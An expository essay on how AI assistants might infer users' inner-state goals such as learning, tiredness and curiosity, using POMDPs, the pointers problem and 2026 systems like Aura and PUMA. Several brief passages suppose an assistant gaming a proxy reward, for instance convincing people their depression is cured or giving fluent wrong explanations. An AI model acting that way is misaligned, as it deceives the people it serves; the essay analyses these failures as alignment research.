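# Inferring goals that depend on a person's inner states

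## Goals about inner states and why behaviour shows so little of them

An inner-state goal is one whose fulfilment depends on the person's own mind or body, such as understanding something or not being exhausted. An outcome goal is one that people can check in the outside world, such as finishing a program. To help someone, an AI assistant has to find out which goals of both kinds they have. Researchers call this problem value learning, and they have mostly approached it by inferring people's values from their behaviour. This is difficult because, as De Font-Reaulx (2023) argues in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, people care about much more than their actions can show. The paper proposes inferring some values from other values, and not only from behaviour. Behaviour reveals especially little about inner-state goals, because people who want quite different things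 for themselves often act alike.

Suppose a person is stuck on a programming exercise and asks an assistant for the full solution. They may just want the exercise finished (goal F). They may want to learn how to solve exercises like it (goal L) and expect a worked solution to help. Or they may want to learn but be too tired to go on after three hours of trying. They type the same sentence in all three cases. If they have goal F, the assistant should give them the code. A rested learner would probably gain more from a hint. It is less clear what a tired learner should get, maybe the solution now and a similar exercise tomorrow.

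The choice of help affects how much people learn. *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) compares 29 programming students who had AI assistance with 26 who had none. The assisted students scored higher on the coding assessment, averaging 0.89 against 0.69, and finished one of the tasks in about half the time. The unassisted students scored higher on the retention quiz both times it was given. Right after the session, 24% of the assisted students could not recall a single line of code, compared with 4% of the others. At the later check, the figures were 41% and 4%. Recalling a line of code is a limited measure of learning, but the quiz results are consistent with it. Someone with goal F would therefore prefer to have the assistance, and someone with goal L would prefer to work without it.

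Asking an AI for help doesn't seem to be, in itself, a sign of not wanting to learn. Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for practising competitive programming, from 2018 to 2025, and linked them to two contests that prohibit AI and supervise entrants in person. The patterns are consistent with AI replacing practice for some users and adding to it for others, and with the contests' qualifying rounds admitting mainly the second group. These are associations in records, so other explanations may also fit. But if Yao is right, telling the two groups apart required a test without AI, and an assistant seldom has such a test available in the middle of a conversation.

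Some inner-state goals are about how a person feels, such as enjoying something or being relieved that a job is over. Others are about what a person understands or can do, such as understanding recursion or being able to write a loop unaided. Enjoyment is itself a feeling, but people can feel that they understand something when they don't. A reader can come away from a clear solution convinced that they understand it, then fail the next exercise. An assistant that aims for the feeling of understanding will serve learners badly, even though they will often thank it.

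Every one of these goals leaves some trace in behaviour. The trouble is how many other things leave the same trace.

| Inner state | What the person wants | Trace in behaviour | What else leaves that trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curiosity | To find out how something works, for its own sake | Follow-up questions, detours from the task | Confusion; a task that happens to need the answer; putting off the hard part |
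| Fatigue | To stop or ease off before exhaustion | Short messages, long pauses, requests for the finished thing | Boredom; a deadline; an interruption; goal F |
| Learning | To be able to do it alone next time | Attempts before asking, requests for an explanation | Checking code before handing it in; a course rule against copying |
| Felt experience | To enjoy the work, or feel relief | Long sessions, return visits, thanks | Habit; politeness; lack of an alternative |

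### The exercise example in numbers

A reward function assigns a number to each option or outcome, and a higher number means that the person values it more. People do not always take the option with the highest number, so models of human behaviour commonly use softmax choice, a rule by which a person picks better options more often but not always:

P(a) = exp(β·V(a)) / Σ_b exp(β·V(b))

Here P(a) is the probability of choosing option a, V(a) is its value to the person, and the sum runs over all the options b. The number β sets how reliably the person picks the best option. At β = 0 they choose at random, and when β is very large they almost always pick the best one.

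In an example with invented values, the person doing the exercise can ask for the full solution or a hint, and β is 1. With goal F, the solution is worth 2 and the hint 0. With goal L, the solution is worth 0 and the hint 1, because working from a hint teaches more. Tiredness lowers the hint's value by 2 for a learner (someone with goal L), because a hint leaves them work to do, so a tired learner values it at −1. Someone with goal F wants the solution anyway, so the example ignores whether they are tired. The formula then gives an 88% chance that a person with goal F asks for the full solution, compared with 27% for a rested learner and 73% for a tired one.

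Inverse reinforcement learning runs this reasoning backwards, from observed actions to the reward function that would explain them. Suppose the assistant begins with a 50% probability on F, 25% on a rested learner and 25% on a tired one. The person then asks for the full solution. The assistant multiplies each starting probability by the chance of that request in that case, then rescales the results to total 100%. This gives 64% for F, 10% for the rested learner and 26% for the tired learner. The request has mostly counted against the rested learner, and the probability that the person wants to learn is still 36%.

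A request for a hint would have been better evidence, since it would have lowered the probability of F to 19%. If tiredness lowered the hint's value by 3 instead of 2, the tired learner would ask for the solution exactly as often as the person with goal F, because softmax choice depends only on the gap in value between the options, which would be 2 for both. No number of such requests could then distinguish the two.

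The goal and the tiredness are both hidden states, which affect behaviour or value but which the assistant cannot observe directly. The percentages make up the assistant's belief, which is its probability distribution over the hidden states given everything it has observed. A partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, models step-by-step decisions under this kind of uncertainty. The true state changes from one step to the next, partly because of what the assistant does. The assistant receives only noisy observations of that state, revises its belief after each one, and chooses actions for the current and future reward it expects under that belief. Tiredness suits this model well because it builds up over a session.

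But this arithmetic depended on the large assumption that the assistant's list of hidden states already had entries for "tired" and "wants to learn", and that those entries meant what the person means by the words.

### The pointers problem

In *The Pointers Problem* (2020), the alignment researcher John Wentworth gave the best-known statement of what can go wrong with that assumption. He starts from an idealised human who has a model of the world and chooses whatever action has the highest expected utility according to it. Most of the variables in that model are latent, meaning that the person infers them from sense data and never observes them directly. Trees, cars and another person's happiness are all latent variables. Wentworth argues that human values are a function of these variables, and that people care about the variables' true values rather than their own estimates. Someone who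 wants a friend to be happy does not get what they want if the friend's smile is really a grimace.

The pointers problem is then to say what, if anything, in the world or in an AI's model corresponds to the latent variables in the person's model. There may be nothing, as in Wentworth's example of a person who values the happiness of ghosts. Other concepts seem to match something, since even an alien with a very different picture of the world could notice the pattern that people call "tree". But an AI has no general way to tell which kind of concept it is dealing with. If it adopts the person's model of the world, it also adopts the person's mistakes, but if it uses a better model of its own, that model may not contain the things the person cares about.

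Abram Demski (2021), in *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations*, gives an example much closer to inner-state goals than ghosts are. Many psychologists think depression is a set of problems that strongly reinforce one another, though people talk about it as if it were a single hidden cause. Demski imagines an AI that tracks all of those problems in detail but has no variable for depression. The people it is meant to help want to be rid of depression but cannot take in the detail. It would be a bad solution for the AI to try to convince them that their depression has been cured. "Tired" and "understands recursion" could easily turn out to name sets of linked things too.

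An assistant might try to get around the problem by showing people possible outcomes and asking for a ranking. Wentworth uses an example to explain why this fails. An AI shows someone pictures from two possible worlds, one of which has a genocide going on out of view, and the person ranks the worlds as equal. If the pictures include a few news photographs of mass graves, the person ranks that world low, and the AI may conclude that people prefer genocides to go unreported. A milder version occurs in the exercise example, where two sessions both end with working code and a thank-you, but the person can do the next exercise alone after only one of them. Anyone ranking the transcripts would rank them as equal, and more rankings would not help if the transcripts never show the difference.

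Ranking the assistant's *actions* instead doesn't remove the difficulty, because the person then has to predict how each action would affect them. A learner, for example, may not know whether a hint or a full solution would teach them more. Introspection is also a limited guide. According to a later post, *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter*, people can see even their own values only through the reward signals their brains receive.

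Watching choices runs into the same wall, for a reason that a short derivation in the comments under Wentworth's post makes exact. Write X_O for what the person observes, X_A for what they do, and u(X) for their utility, which depends on latent variables too. Now define a second utility function by averaging over the latent variables:

u′(X_O, X_A) = E[u(X) | X_O, X_A]

Suppose u depends on whether a person really understands recursion, while u′ depends only on things like explanations read, tests passed and keys pressed, each weighted by how much understanding usually goes with it. A person who maximises u makes the same choices every time as a person who maximises u′, so an assistant that learned u′ would predict the learner perfectly. It could still go badly wrong once it began to act, by supplying these things without the understanding that used to accompany them.

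People can tell later whether they achieved some goals, but not others. In a later review of his own post, Wentworth imagines paying someone to engrave names on a plaque and launch it out of the solar system. If the names were left off, the customer might never find out. Learners can get a fair idea from next month's exam of whether they learned anything. Someone who wanted an enjoyable afternoon has mostly memory to go on.

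### Don't AI systems already understand these words?

The main objection in the comments is that a capable AI will have human concepts anyway. It learns from human writing, so its model presumably contains something that corresponds to happiness, which people can refer to in ordinary English. A later commenter, writing about language models, argues more bluntly that a robot can pass the butter when asked without anyone supplying a mathematical account of what "butter" refers to.

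Wentworth replies that even if a matching variable exists somewhere in the AI, people can't train the AI towards it unless they know which variable it is or have some other way to single it out. If they use training examples, for instance, these have to reward the thing they want and not something that usually comes along with it.

The strength of this reply depends on the goal. It is weak when someone wants the butter, because everyone at the table can see whether the butter arrived and a wrong guess lasts only a few seconds. It is stronger when the goal is learning, because a wrong guess and a right one can look identical to everyone, including the learner, until the next test. The objection is probably correct that language models have removed most of the mystery from the *concept*, since an assistant can explain at length how finishing an exercise differs from learning from it. But the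 assistant can explain this without knowing which of the two a particular person wants, or whether that person is learning.

Demski doubts that an assistant whose model is more detailed than the person's should simply look for the closest translation between the two models, since there may be no good one. He suggests letting the person's own standards decide what counts as tracking the truth. The assistant's estimate of a latent variable should track the variable's true value, as the person understands it, and not just the person's estimate, because then fooling the person would count as success. This allows the assistant to know better than the person, just as people can trust an excellent psychiatrist's judgement of how depressed they are over their own, or trust a good teacher who thinks they haven't understood yet.

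One reviewer of Wentworth's post sketches how to build something similar out of POMDPs. The reward is defined on the states of a simple model that the person uses. Each more detailed hypothesis about the world includes a map from its states to the simple ones. An assistant could then have an elaborate account of sleep and attention, and "tired" would cover whichever detailed states map to it. The reviewer admits that the sketch leaves open questions, including what to do when two hypotheses predict the same observations but disagree about the reward, as with the tired learner and the person with goal F.

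Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, make some mathematical progress on when concepts carry over from one model to another. They consider two agents who make identical predictions about what they can observe but may explain it with different latent variables. They prove that if one agent's latent variable meets two conditions, it must be a function of the other agent's. Mediation requires that, once the latent variable is known, separate observations carry no further information about each other. Redundancy requires that each observation alone is enough to work out the latent variable. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium meets both conditions, because every chunk of the gas has the same temperature and, given that temperature, the fine detail of one chunk doesn't help predict the fine detail of another. Without redundancy, the result is no longer guaranteed, since the other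 agent might use one of the observations as its latent variable. Both results still hold when there are small errors in the conditions.

Wentworth's *The Plan − 2025 Update* (2025) describes this work as a major step that leaves more to be done. Zarncke's *The Open Problems of the AI Alignment Field and Their Cruxes* (2026) still lists the pointers problem under value learning.

Skill passes this test fairly well. Wentworth and Lorell consider a coin with an unknown bias that is flipped 1,000 times and then another 1,000. Unless the coin is close to fair, either batch alone will show which side comes up more often. Similarly, if a person does two long batches of exercises, either batch will show whether the person "solves most problems of this type". Any model that accounts for what the batches have in common will then contain that fact, at least approximately, under whatever name.

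Enjoyment looks much harder to infer, because a person can smile or stay for a long session without enjoying it. A commenter on Wentworth's update worries more generally that concepts such as love, humour and probably consciousness depend on the sort of mind that has them, and may come less naturally to an AI than to a human. Even when inferring skill, an assistant helping with one exercise has perhaps two pieces of evidence. It will be uncertain about the person for most of the conversation, and its model needs to represent that uncertainty.

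## Putting the person's inner state into the assistant's model

To represent that uncertainty in a POMDP when the person's mind affects the outcome, it helps to split the state into three parts, s = (w, x, g). The world state w covers what anyone could check, such as whether the code runs. The inner state x covers the person's tiredness, skills and opinions. The goal g is what the person wants, such as F or L in the exercise example. The assistant can usually see w but has to infer x and g. For simplicity, we assume that g stays the same throughout a conversation.

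Both the person and the assistant can change the state. If a_H is the person's action and a_A is the assistant's, the model needs these probabilities:

P(w′, x′ | w, x, a_H, a_A) = P(w′ | w, a_H, a_A) · P(x′ | x, w, a_H, a_A)

The first factor covers effects on the world, such as new code in a file. The second covers effects on the person. A hint, for example, may leave them both more skilled and more tired. The goal doesn't appear in the formula because it has its effect through the person's choices, which follow P(a_H | w, x, g). Softmax choice is one way to specify that distribution.

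Each signal, such as a short message, a long pause or a frown, also needs an observation model, P(o_i | w, x, g), which gives the probability of seeing that signal in each state. If the signals are independent once the state is known, the assistant can multiply their probabilities, but often they aren't. For example, someone with a train to catch will send short messages and skip the explanations, and an assistant whose model doesn't include the train will count both as evidence of tiredness.

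The last part is the reward R(w, x; g), where the goal selects which reward function applies:

R(w, x; F) = 1 if the exercise is finished, and 0 otherwise

R(w, x; L) = k(x) − c·e(x)

Here k(x) is 1 if the person could now do a similar exercise alone, e(x) is 1 if they are exhausted, and c is how much they mind exhaustion. In line with Demski's suggestion, the reward depends on the person's actual skill, not on anyone's estimate of it.

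Models like this are older than language-model assistants. In 2011, Miquel Ramírez and Héctor Geffner showed how to infer the goal of an agent acting in a POMDP. Around the same time, Jesse Hoey and colleagues built an assistant that watched people with dementia wash their hands and prompted them when they got stuck. Its hidden state included how aware and responsive the person was. *Towards Intention Recognition for Robotic Assistants Through Online POMDP Planning* (Saborío and Hertzberg, 2024) combines a robot's variables and a factory worker's in one state. The model simulates the worker's actions independently of the robot, which is reasonable for someone assembling parts. For a learner, it would omit the most important effect, that the help changes the person.

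### Running the belief update once

The assistant revises its belief with a standard formula, which Lauri, Hsu and Pajarinen (2022) give in *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes in Robotics*:

b′(s′) = P(o | s′, a) · Σ_s P(s′ | s, a) · b(s) / P(o | b, a)

Here b is the old belief, a is the action just taken and o is the new observation. The sum predicts the next state before the assistant sees o. Multiplying by the chance of o in each possible next state corrects that prediction, and the division makes the probabilities add up to 100%.

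Suppose the assistant knows that the person wants to learn, and thinks they are equally likely to be rested or tired. It gives a hint. Working on a hint tires a rested person 20% of the time, and a tired person stays tired 90% of the time, so the predicted chance that the person is now tired is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.9, or 55%. The person then asks for the full solution. In the exercise example, a tired learner does this 73% of the time and a rested one 27%. Multiplying gives 0.55 × 0.73 = 0.40 for tired and 0.45 × 0.27 = 0.12 for rested. Dividing 0.40 by the sum of the two gives a 77% chance that the person is tired.

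Suppose the assistant had suggested a break first, and that breaks refresh half of tired people and don't tire fresh ones. The predicted chance that the person was tired would have been 25%, and the same request would have raised it only to 48%. An assistant that models the person's messages but not its own effect on the person would reach the same estimate whether or not it had suggested a break.

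### The person has a POMDP too

The belief in this calculation is the assistant's. The person also acts under uncertainty, about the exercise and about themselves, and has their own belief. The two beliefs are easy to confuse because the mathematics is the same. In the assistant's model, the person's belief is another hidden part of x.

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *AutoToM*, give a formula for inferring such a belief. AutoToM is a system that answers questions about what people in a story or video think and want. With b_H for the person's belief, b_H⁻ for their earlier belief and o_H for what they saw, the formula is:

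P(b_H | w, a_H) ∝ Σ P(a_H | b_H, g) · P(b_H | b_H⁻, o_H) · P(o_H | w) · P(b_H⁻) · P(g)

The sum runs over everything the observer doesn't know: the person's earlier belief, what they saw and their goal. The observer considers what the person might have seen, what they would then believe, and whether someone with that belief would have acted as the person did.

When helping someone learn, the assistant needs to keep the learner's belief about what they understand separate from its own estimate. Suppose a learner feels 90% sure of understanding recursion and asks to move on to the next topic. The request depends on that feeling, whether or not it is correct. Suppose also that people who feel this way are right half the time after reading a full solution, and 80% of the time after working from a hint. The assistant should put the chance that the learner understands at 50% in the first case and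 80% in the second. If it confused the learner's belief with its own, it would put it at 90% in both. People can misjudge their own tiredness as well, so x may need one entry for how tired someone is and another for how tired they think they are. If someone writes "I'm exhausted" because they have worked out that this gets them the full solution, the assistant also has to model the person's beliefs about how it responds.

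The set of variables in x could grow without limit, so AutoToM has a rule for deciding which to include. A language model proposes an initial set of mental variables. The system then tries adding others and keeps one only if it makes the answer more certain by more than a fixed penalty per variable. This keeps the model small, but it would work badly in the exercise example. When the system is inferring the person's goal and the model treats every learner as rested, a request for the full solution gives F a probability of 77%. Adding tiredness lowers this to 64%. The second answer is better but less certain, so the rule would reject tiredness. Even if the first model had already averaged over tired and rested learners, the rule would reject tiredness, because adding it would leave the certainty unchanged. Certainty is a poor test of whether a model of a person is complete, since the missing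 variables are often the ones that would have made the answer less certain.

### Writing "she wants to know" as a reward

Curiosity is awkward to fit into a POMDP because the usual reward depends on the state and the action, not on what anyone knows. Information is valuable there only when it helps the agent earn more reward. Lauri and colleagues illustrate this with the Tiger problem, in which one door hides a treasure worth 10 and another hides a tiger that carries a penalty of 100. Each time the agent listens, it reduces its reward by 1 and hears the tiger on the correct side 85% of the time. After listening once, opening the door more likely to hide the treasure loses 6.5 on average. After two sounds from the same side, it gains about 6.7, so the agent listens before opening a door.

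Suppose someone is curious about why her program is slow, and the cause must be either A or B. An ordinary reward, which assigns a value to each cause, cannot describe her curiosity. Its expected value under her beliefs b is b(A)·r(A) + b(B)·r(B). If both values are 1, the total is 1 whether she is certain or has no idea. If the values differ, the reward describes someone who hopes for the cause with the higher value.

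Araya-López, Buffet and colleagues (2010), in *A POMDP Extension with Belief-dependent Rewards*, solved this by letting the reward depend on the belief itself. They call the result a ρPOMDP. One of their rewards is the negative entropy, which measures how far a belief is from complete uncertainty:

ρ(b) = log₂|S| + Σ_s b(s) · log₂ b(s)

Here |S| is the number of possible states. With two possible causes, the reward is 0 when they are equally likely, 0.53 when one has a probability of 90%, and 1 when one is certain. Araya-López and colleagues also prove that if the reward is convex in the belief, as this one is, the long-run value is too, and existing planning methods need only limited changes. Planners have since become more general; for instance, *Anytime Incremental ρPOMDP Planning in Continuous Spaces* (2025) handles states that vary continuously.

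Araya-López and colleagues consider the objection that information is always a means to something else, so a properly specified problem would never need a reward for information. They reply that designers sometimes separate the search for information from its use, as in surveillance or exploration. For inner-state goals, a simpler reply is that some people just like to know things.

For a curious person, the belief in the reward formula has to be hers. Her reward depends on a belief in her own POMDP, but the assistant's POMDP includes that belief in x, so there the same reward is an ordinary function R(w, x; g) of a hidden state. An assistant that used its own belief instead would be rewarded for finding out about her, and might keep asking her questions without explaining why the program is slow.

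Negative entropy has another flaw as a measure of what she wants, because it rewards confidence whether or not the confidence is justified. If she is 90% sure of the wrong cause, she still scores 0.53. An alternative is to score the probability that she gives to the true cause, s*:

R = log₂|S| + log₂ b_H(s*)

This gives 0.85 if she is 90% sure of the right cause and −2.32 if she is 90% sure of the wrong one. If her 90% judgements are right nine times in ten, the average is 0.53, the same as before. So the two rewards agree on average for a person whose confidence matches their accuracy, and differ for everybody else. They differ greatly when the assistant can affect her confidence directly, since a fluent wrong explanation would earn nearly the maximum reward under the first.

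### Current systems and what they take as the truth

Several systems from 2026 combine a language model with some account of the user's mind. *Aura* (Schuchert and Holz, 2026) describes a system that uses the reader's face to adapt its explanations. *MindZero* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to train models to infer a person's goals from their actions. For *Mind2Dialogue* (2026), Wang, Zhou and colleagues wrote a simulator whose users have recorded thoughts, and trained chat models on the resulting conversations. PUMA, from *Know You Before You Speak* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), estimates how ready a counselling client is to change. Nobody can look up a person's true inner state, so each team had to use a substitute.

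| System | Hidden state | What counted as the truth | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aura | Engaged, confused, frustrated or bored | Labels on video clips; states in sessions written by GPT-4o | 20 people |
| MindZero | Goals and beliefs in simple physical tasks | No labels in training; known goals and beliefs in tests | Simulated agents and 12 people |
| Mind2Dialogue | Moods, concerns, values and unresolved goals | Whatever the simulator had set | Written benchmarks, no live users |
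| PUMA | One of three stages of readiness | Labels on counselling transcripts | Transcripts and simulated clients |

Aura is the closest to the model above. A network estimates the probabilities of seven basic emotions from webcam video, and a set of weights converts these into the four states. The weights come from DAiSEE, a collection of more than 9,000 labelled clips made for research on online learning. Aura then updates its belief and can change style at the end of a sentence, for instance by giving an example or a summary. Its reward is positive when the person is engaged and negative in the other three states. Long records of real people moving between these states are scarce, so Schuchert and Holz estimated the transition probabilities from 24,929 sessions generated by GPT-4o. Aura's predictions, such as whether an example will clear up someone's confusion, are therefore based on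 how GPT-4o simulated people's reactions.

In the study, 20 people used Aura, Llama-3 and GPT-4o to learn distinctions such as the one between two kinds of statistical error. They spent an average of 73 seconds in conversation with Aura, 100 with Llama-3 and 93 with GPT-4o. They rated their own gain in understanding at 0.59 with Aura and 0.41 with Llama-3, on a scale where 1 means reaching the top rating. But they got about 90% of the quiz right with all three, which left little room for improvement. Reaching the same score in less time with Aura is still a benefit.

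It is less clear that Aura saved time by reading faces correctly. The participants rated their own confusion, frustration, boredom and engagement, but Schuchert and Holz do not compare these ratings with Aura's beliefs. They also did not test a version that changed its style without looking at the face, so the shorter or simpler styles may have helped by themselves. Another limitation is that Aura never takes an action to find out the person's state, because its planning rule averages the value each action would have if that state were known.

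MindZero avoids the need for labels. During training, a model watches part of a task, proposes several hypotheses m_i about the person's mind, and gives each a probability q_i. Its reward is:

Σ q_i · log[P(actions | m_i) · P(m_i)] − Σ q_i · log q_i

The first sum favours hypotheses that are plausible and explain the actions. The second favours keeping several of them open. For a given list of hypotheses, the best probabilities are those given by Bayes' rule. Keeping several open was important in a simulated household, where the trained assistant helped people finish tasks 19.1% faster, but only 10.3% faster when it kept a single hypothesis and 5.2% faster without the second sum. In the test with 12 people, the speedup was 19.7%, compared with 2.6% for the same small model before training. The much larger Gemini-3-Flash reached 23.4%, but the difference from MindZero was not statistically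 significant.

These results are good for goals such as setting a table, but they don't show that the method would work for goals such as L. Training without labels can teach a model to explain behaviour very well. But when a tired learner and a person with goal F choose alike, as they can in the exercise example, both hypotheses explain the actions equally well, and the reward can separate them only through the prior, P(m_i). In the household tasks, that prior came from a language model's judgement of which goals were sensible.

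Wang and colleagues built a simulator that gives each invented user an inner state and writes the user's messages from it. The simulator shows the same state to an assistant called the Oracle, which writes the replies. They then train an ordinary chat model to imitate the Oracle without seeing the state. After this training, Qwen2.5-7B's score on one test of following users' preferences rose from 23.4% to 56.8%. Its score on a test of predicting what characters in stories believe rose from 31% to 44%, though another model, OLMo, fell 8 points on that test. Human annotators approved 1,216 of the 1,240 conversations they checked. This supports the claim that the conversations are coherent, but Wang and colleagues say that the simulated states do not measure any real user's mind.

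There is also a subtler difficulty with copying someone who knows more than you do. Wang and colleagues show that the ideal student reproduces the Oracle's replies averaged over all the states that fit the visible conversation:

q̄(y | conversation) = E_s[q(y | conversation, s)]

Suppose 64% of the simulated users who asked for a full solution had goal F and got the code, while the rest were learners and got a hint. A perfect student would then give code 64% of the time and hints 36% of the time, more or less at random. It would not be especially likely to ask which the person wanted, because the Oracle already had that information and little need to ask. Wang and colleagues list methods for drawing out real users' intentions as future work.

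PUMA, like the model above, represents how a state changes separately from how it shows in what the person says. Its states are the stages that counsellors call precontemplation, contemplation and preparation. On 427 labelled turns, it identified the current stage 68.9% of the time, compared with 66.7% for a language model with one long prompt, a difference of about nine turns. PUMA predicted the next stage correctly 71.7% of the time.

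In live conversation the gap was much larger, but the clients were simulated. With one of the underlying language models, PUMA brought 75.9% of them to the preparation stage, compared with 52% for the best rival. The simulated clients move between the same three stages that PUMA tracks, and they become readier when the counsellor's words resemble the beliefs and motives in their profiles. Real clients may not respond this way. A language model also rated PUMA's counselling at 4.37 out of 5 and the human counsellors' at 3.85, but the difference probably reflects the model's judging more than the quality of the counselling.

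PUMA chooses its actions partly to reduce its uncertainty about the client, by minimising expected free energy. Cooper and Velasquez (2026), in *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for ρ-POMDPs*, prove that in some POMDPs minimising expected free energy is the same as adding a belief-dependent reward for information, with a weight of exactly 1. In one of their grid worlds, the method raised the success rate from 2.5% to 66.5%. In another environment, where the penalty for a mistake was no larger than the reward for a success, it explored too much. An assistant that explored too much would ask too many questions about trivial things.

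The proof assumes that gathering information leaves the hidden state unchanged, as it does when someone inspects a bridge. This assumption often fails for people, since asking a smoker how ready they are to quit is part of the counselling, and asking a tired person how tired they are uses up a little more of their patience. PUMA also uses hand-set weights of 0.4 for reducing uncertainty and 0.6 for reaching preferred outcomes, so the result about a natural weight of 1 doesn't apply to it directly.

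PUMA also departs from the theory by rewarding low uncertainty after the client replies, rather than information gain. An action's information gain is the uncertainty about the next state before the reply, minus the uncertainty afterwards. Luo and colleagues drop the first term, arguing that it hardly varies between actions. *Myopic Policy Bounds for Information Acquisition POMDPs* (2016) contains an example in which the two rewards favour different actions. The difference could be serious for an assistant that can change people. An assistant that exhausted all its users would be rewarded for being quite certain that they were tired, even though it had learned nothing about them.

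### Reading faces, and the European rule against it

Schuchert and Holz are cautious about how directly a camera shows x, though it seems to offer a more direct view than typed messages do. They cite a 2019 review by Lisa Feldman Barrett and colleagues for the view that facial expressions are imperfect signals of an inner state and are shaped by culture. They add that their system may misread people with facial paralysis or people whose expressions differ from those in the training data, and that it misses whatever shows only in the voice, the gaze or the rhythm of typing.

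This is hard to check because a label on a video clip records how the clip looked to an annotator. A network that reproduces such labels has learned to read faces as annotators do, so if someone frowns when concentrating, both the annotator and the network may label them as confused.

A camera can also make an assistant overconfident. Suppose a frown is twice as likely when a person is confused as when they aren't. A single frown then raises the probability of confusion from 50% to 67%. But a camera can take 30 pictures a second, and an assistant that treated ten pictures of the same frown as independent evidence would be 99.9% sure the person was confused. Aura smooths its readings and waits for a signal to persist before it changes style, which keeps it from reacting to blinks. Waiting doesn't help with a person who frowns when concentrating, because their frown persists too. The model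 would need another hidden variable for what this person's frown means, and would have to learn that variable's value from something other than the frown.

Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has prohibited using AI to infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The Act's preamble gives some of the same reasons as the scientific critics, including that expressions vary between cultures and situations and even within one person. The prohibition covers only inferences from biometric data such as faces and voices, so an assistant may still guess from the wording of a message that a student is frustrated. It also would not apply to someone practising programming at home for fun, though it probably would apply to a school that wanted to pace its lessons with something like Aura.

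The preamble does not count physical states such as pain and fatigue as emotions. An employer's assistant may therefore be allowed to estimate from a camera that someone is tired, but not that they are bored. Other laws, such as privacy laws, still apply. This distinction is hard to maintain in a model of the person, because a slack face and drooping eyes are evidence of both tiredness and boredom. If a designer leaves boredom out of x to comply with the rule, the assistant will mistake bored people for tired ones.

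## Choosing a model of curiosity and the wish to learn

In the example of the slow program, a curious person's reward rose as she became more certain of the true cause. Under other models of curiosity, a person might instead seek whatever is new or unexpected, or whatever they are getting better at. These motives often lead to the same behaviour, but an assistant that plans ahead for a person would plan different things under each.

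Researchers model curiosity and the wish to learn as intrinsic rewards, meaning value that a person gets from an activity itself rather than from an external reward. *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (Aubret, Matignon and Hassas, 2022) repeats a standard example of two students who do the same maths homework, one because it is interesting and the other for the grade. Only the first has an intrinsic motive. This distinction differs from the one between inner-state goals and outcome goals. Someone who learns recursion purely to pass a job interview has an inner-state goal, since they want to be able to do something, but they may get no intrinsic reward from learning it.

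AI researchers took up intrinsic rewards to help programs learn when points are rare. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, for example, a program has to get a long series of moves right before it scores anything, and random attempts rarely succeed. A bonus for reaching places it has seldom visited encourages it to explore until then. The idea came partly from psychology, and researchers have since fitted the formulas for such bonuses to people's behavior.

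| Intrinsic reward | Formula | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | −log₂ p(s) | People go to what they have seen least |
| Surprise | −log₂ p(s′ given s, a) | People go where they can least predict what comes next |
| Information gain | Σ p_old · log₂(p_old / p_new) | People go where another look would most change their expectations |
| Competence | PC = share of the last 15 attempts that were correct | People go to what they do well, or to what they do badly if the weight on PC is negative |
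| Learning progress | LP = size of the gap between early PC and late PC | People go where their performance is changing |

Here p(s) is the share of the person's past observations that were s. The second formula uses the probability they gave to s′ before taking action a in situation s. In the third, p_old and p_new are their probabilities for the results of an action before and after they see what happens. *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments* (Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested the first three rewards on people. *Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration* (Ten, Kaushik and colleagues, 2021) tested the other two.

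The clearest way to tell these rewards apart is to offer someone a source of noise that nobody can learn to predict. AI researchers call this the noisy TV problem, because an agent that seeks surprise will stop exploring a maze to watch a flickering screen. Suppose one web page shows a random picture out of 50 at every click, and another always shows the same picture. A person who has worked this out gives each random picture a probability of 1/50, so each click on the first page gives her 5.64 bits of surprise, and each click on the second gives her none. The first page also scores higher on novelty. If she has divided her clicks evenly, each random picture makes up about 1% of what she has seen and is worth 6.64 bits, compared with 1 bit for the picture on the second page. The first page would still be ahead after hours of clicking.

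If she wanted information gain, she would eventually stop clicking, because she would learn less and less from each click. If she begins by treating the 50 pictures as equally likely and adjusts her estimates as she counts, the first click gives her about 0.0086 bits. Once she has seen each picture ten times, another click gives her about 0.0001 bits. By then she has learned that the page is random, and there is nothing else to learn. She would also stop if she wanted learning progress, because however long she practised guessing the next picture, she would be right about one time in 50.

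Aubret and colleagues find the same division among methods for AI agents. Noise attracts agents that seek prediction errors or rarely visited states, but agents that seek information gain or learning progress mostly don't stay with it. However, information gain and learning progress are harder to compute, and researchers have mostly demonstrated these methods in simpler environments.

### Searching for money near a noisy TV

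Modirshanechi and colleagues built a noisy TV into an experiment with people. They recruited 63 participants and analysed 57, leaving out two who didn't finish and four who took more than three times as many actions as their group's average. Participants moved between 61 images by clicking on one of three disks below each image. They had to reach a goal image five times and knew there were three goal images, worth 2, 3 and 4 Swiss francs.

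The other 58 images included a path of six that led to the goals, two traps that sent people back to the start, and a random region of 50. One disk below the fourth image on the path led into the random region. Inside that region, one disk always led back out, and the other two led to another random image.

The path almost always ended at the same goal, since the chance of reaching either of the others was about one in 100 million. The researchers had randomly set that goal's value for each participant. It was 2 francs for 21 of the people analysed, 3 francs for 19 and 4 francs for 17. Participants who had found 2 francs had a good reason to look for something better, unlike those who had found 4 francs.

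The 2-franc group searched the longest before returning to the goal they knew, and they were no quicker in the fifth round than in the second. The 4-franc group searched much less, but some still spent time in the random region. People don't seem to have been simply lost, because 30 of the 57 could draw the whole path correctly at the end.

To find out what was drawing people in, the researchers fitted models that keep two running estimates for every action. Q_ext is the money that the action should eventually bring, and Q_int is the intrinsic reward. The chance of an action follows a form of softmax choice:

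P(a) ∝ exp(β_ext·Q_ext + β_int·Q_int)

One version used novelty as the intrinsic reward, one used surprise and one used information gain. A fourth had no intrinsic reward and explored only because it began with optimistic estimates of the money. The researchers fitted each version to two thirds of the participants and tested it on the remaining third, repeating this so that each third was used once as the test. The novelty version clearly performed best overall, with information gain second, and it also performed best within each of the three groups. The researchers then simulated participants with each version, and those simulated with the novelty version came closest to the real ones across 43 summary measures of behaviour.

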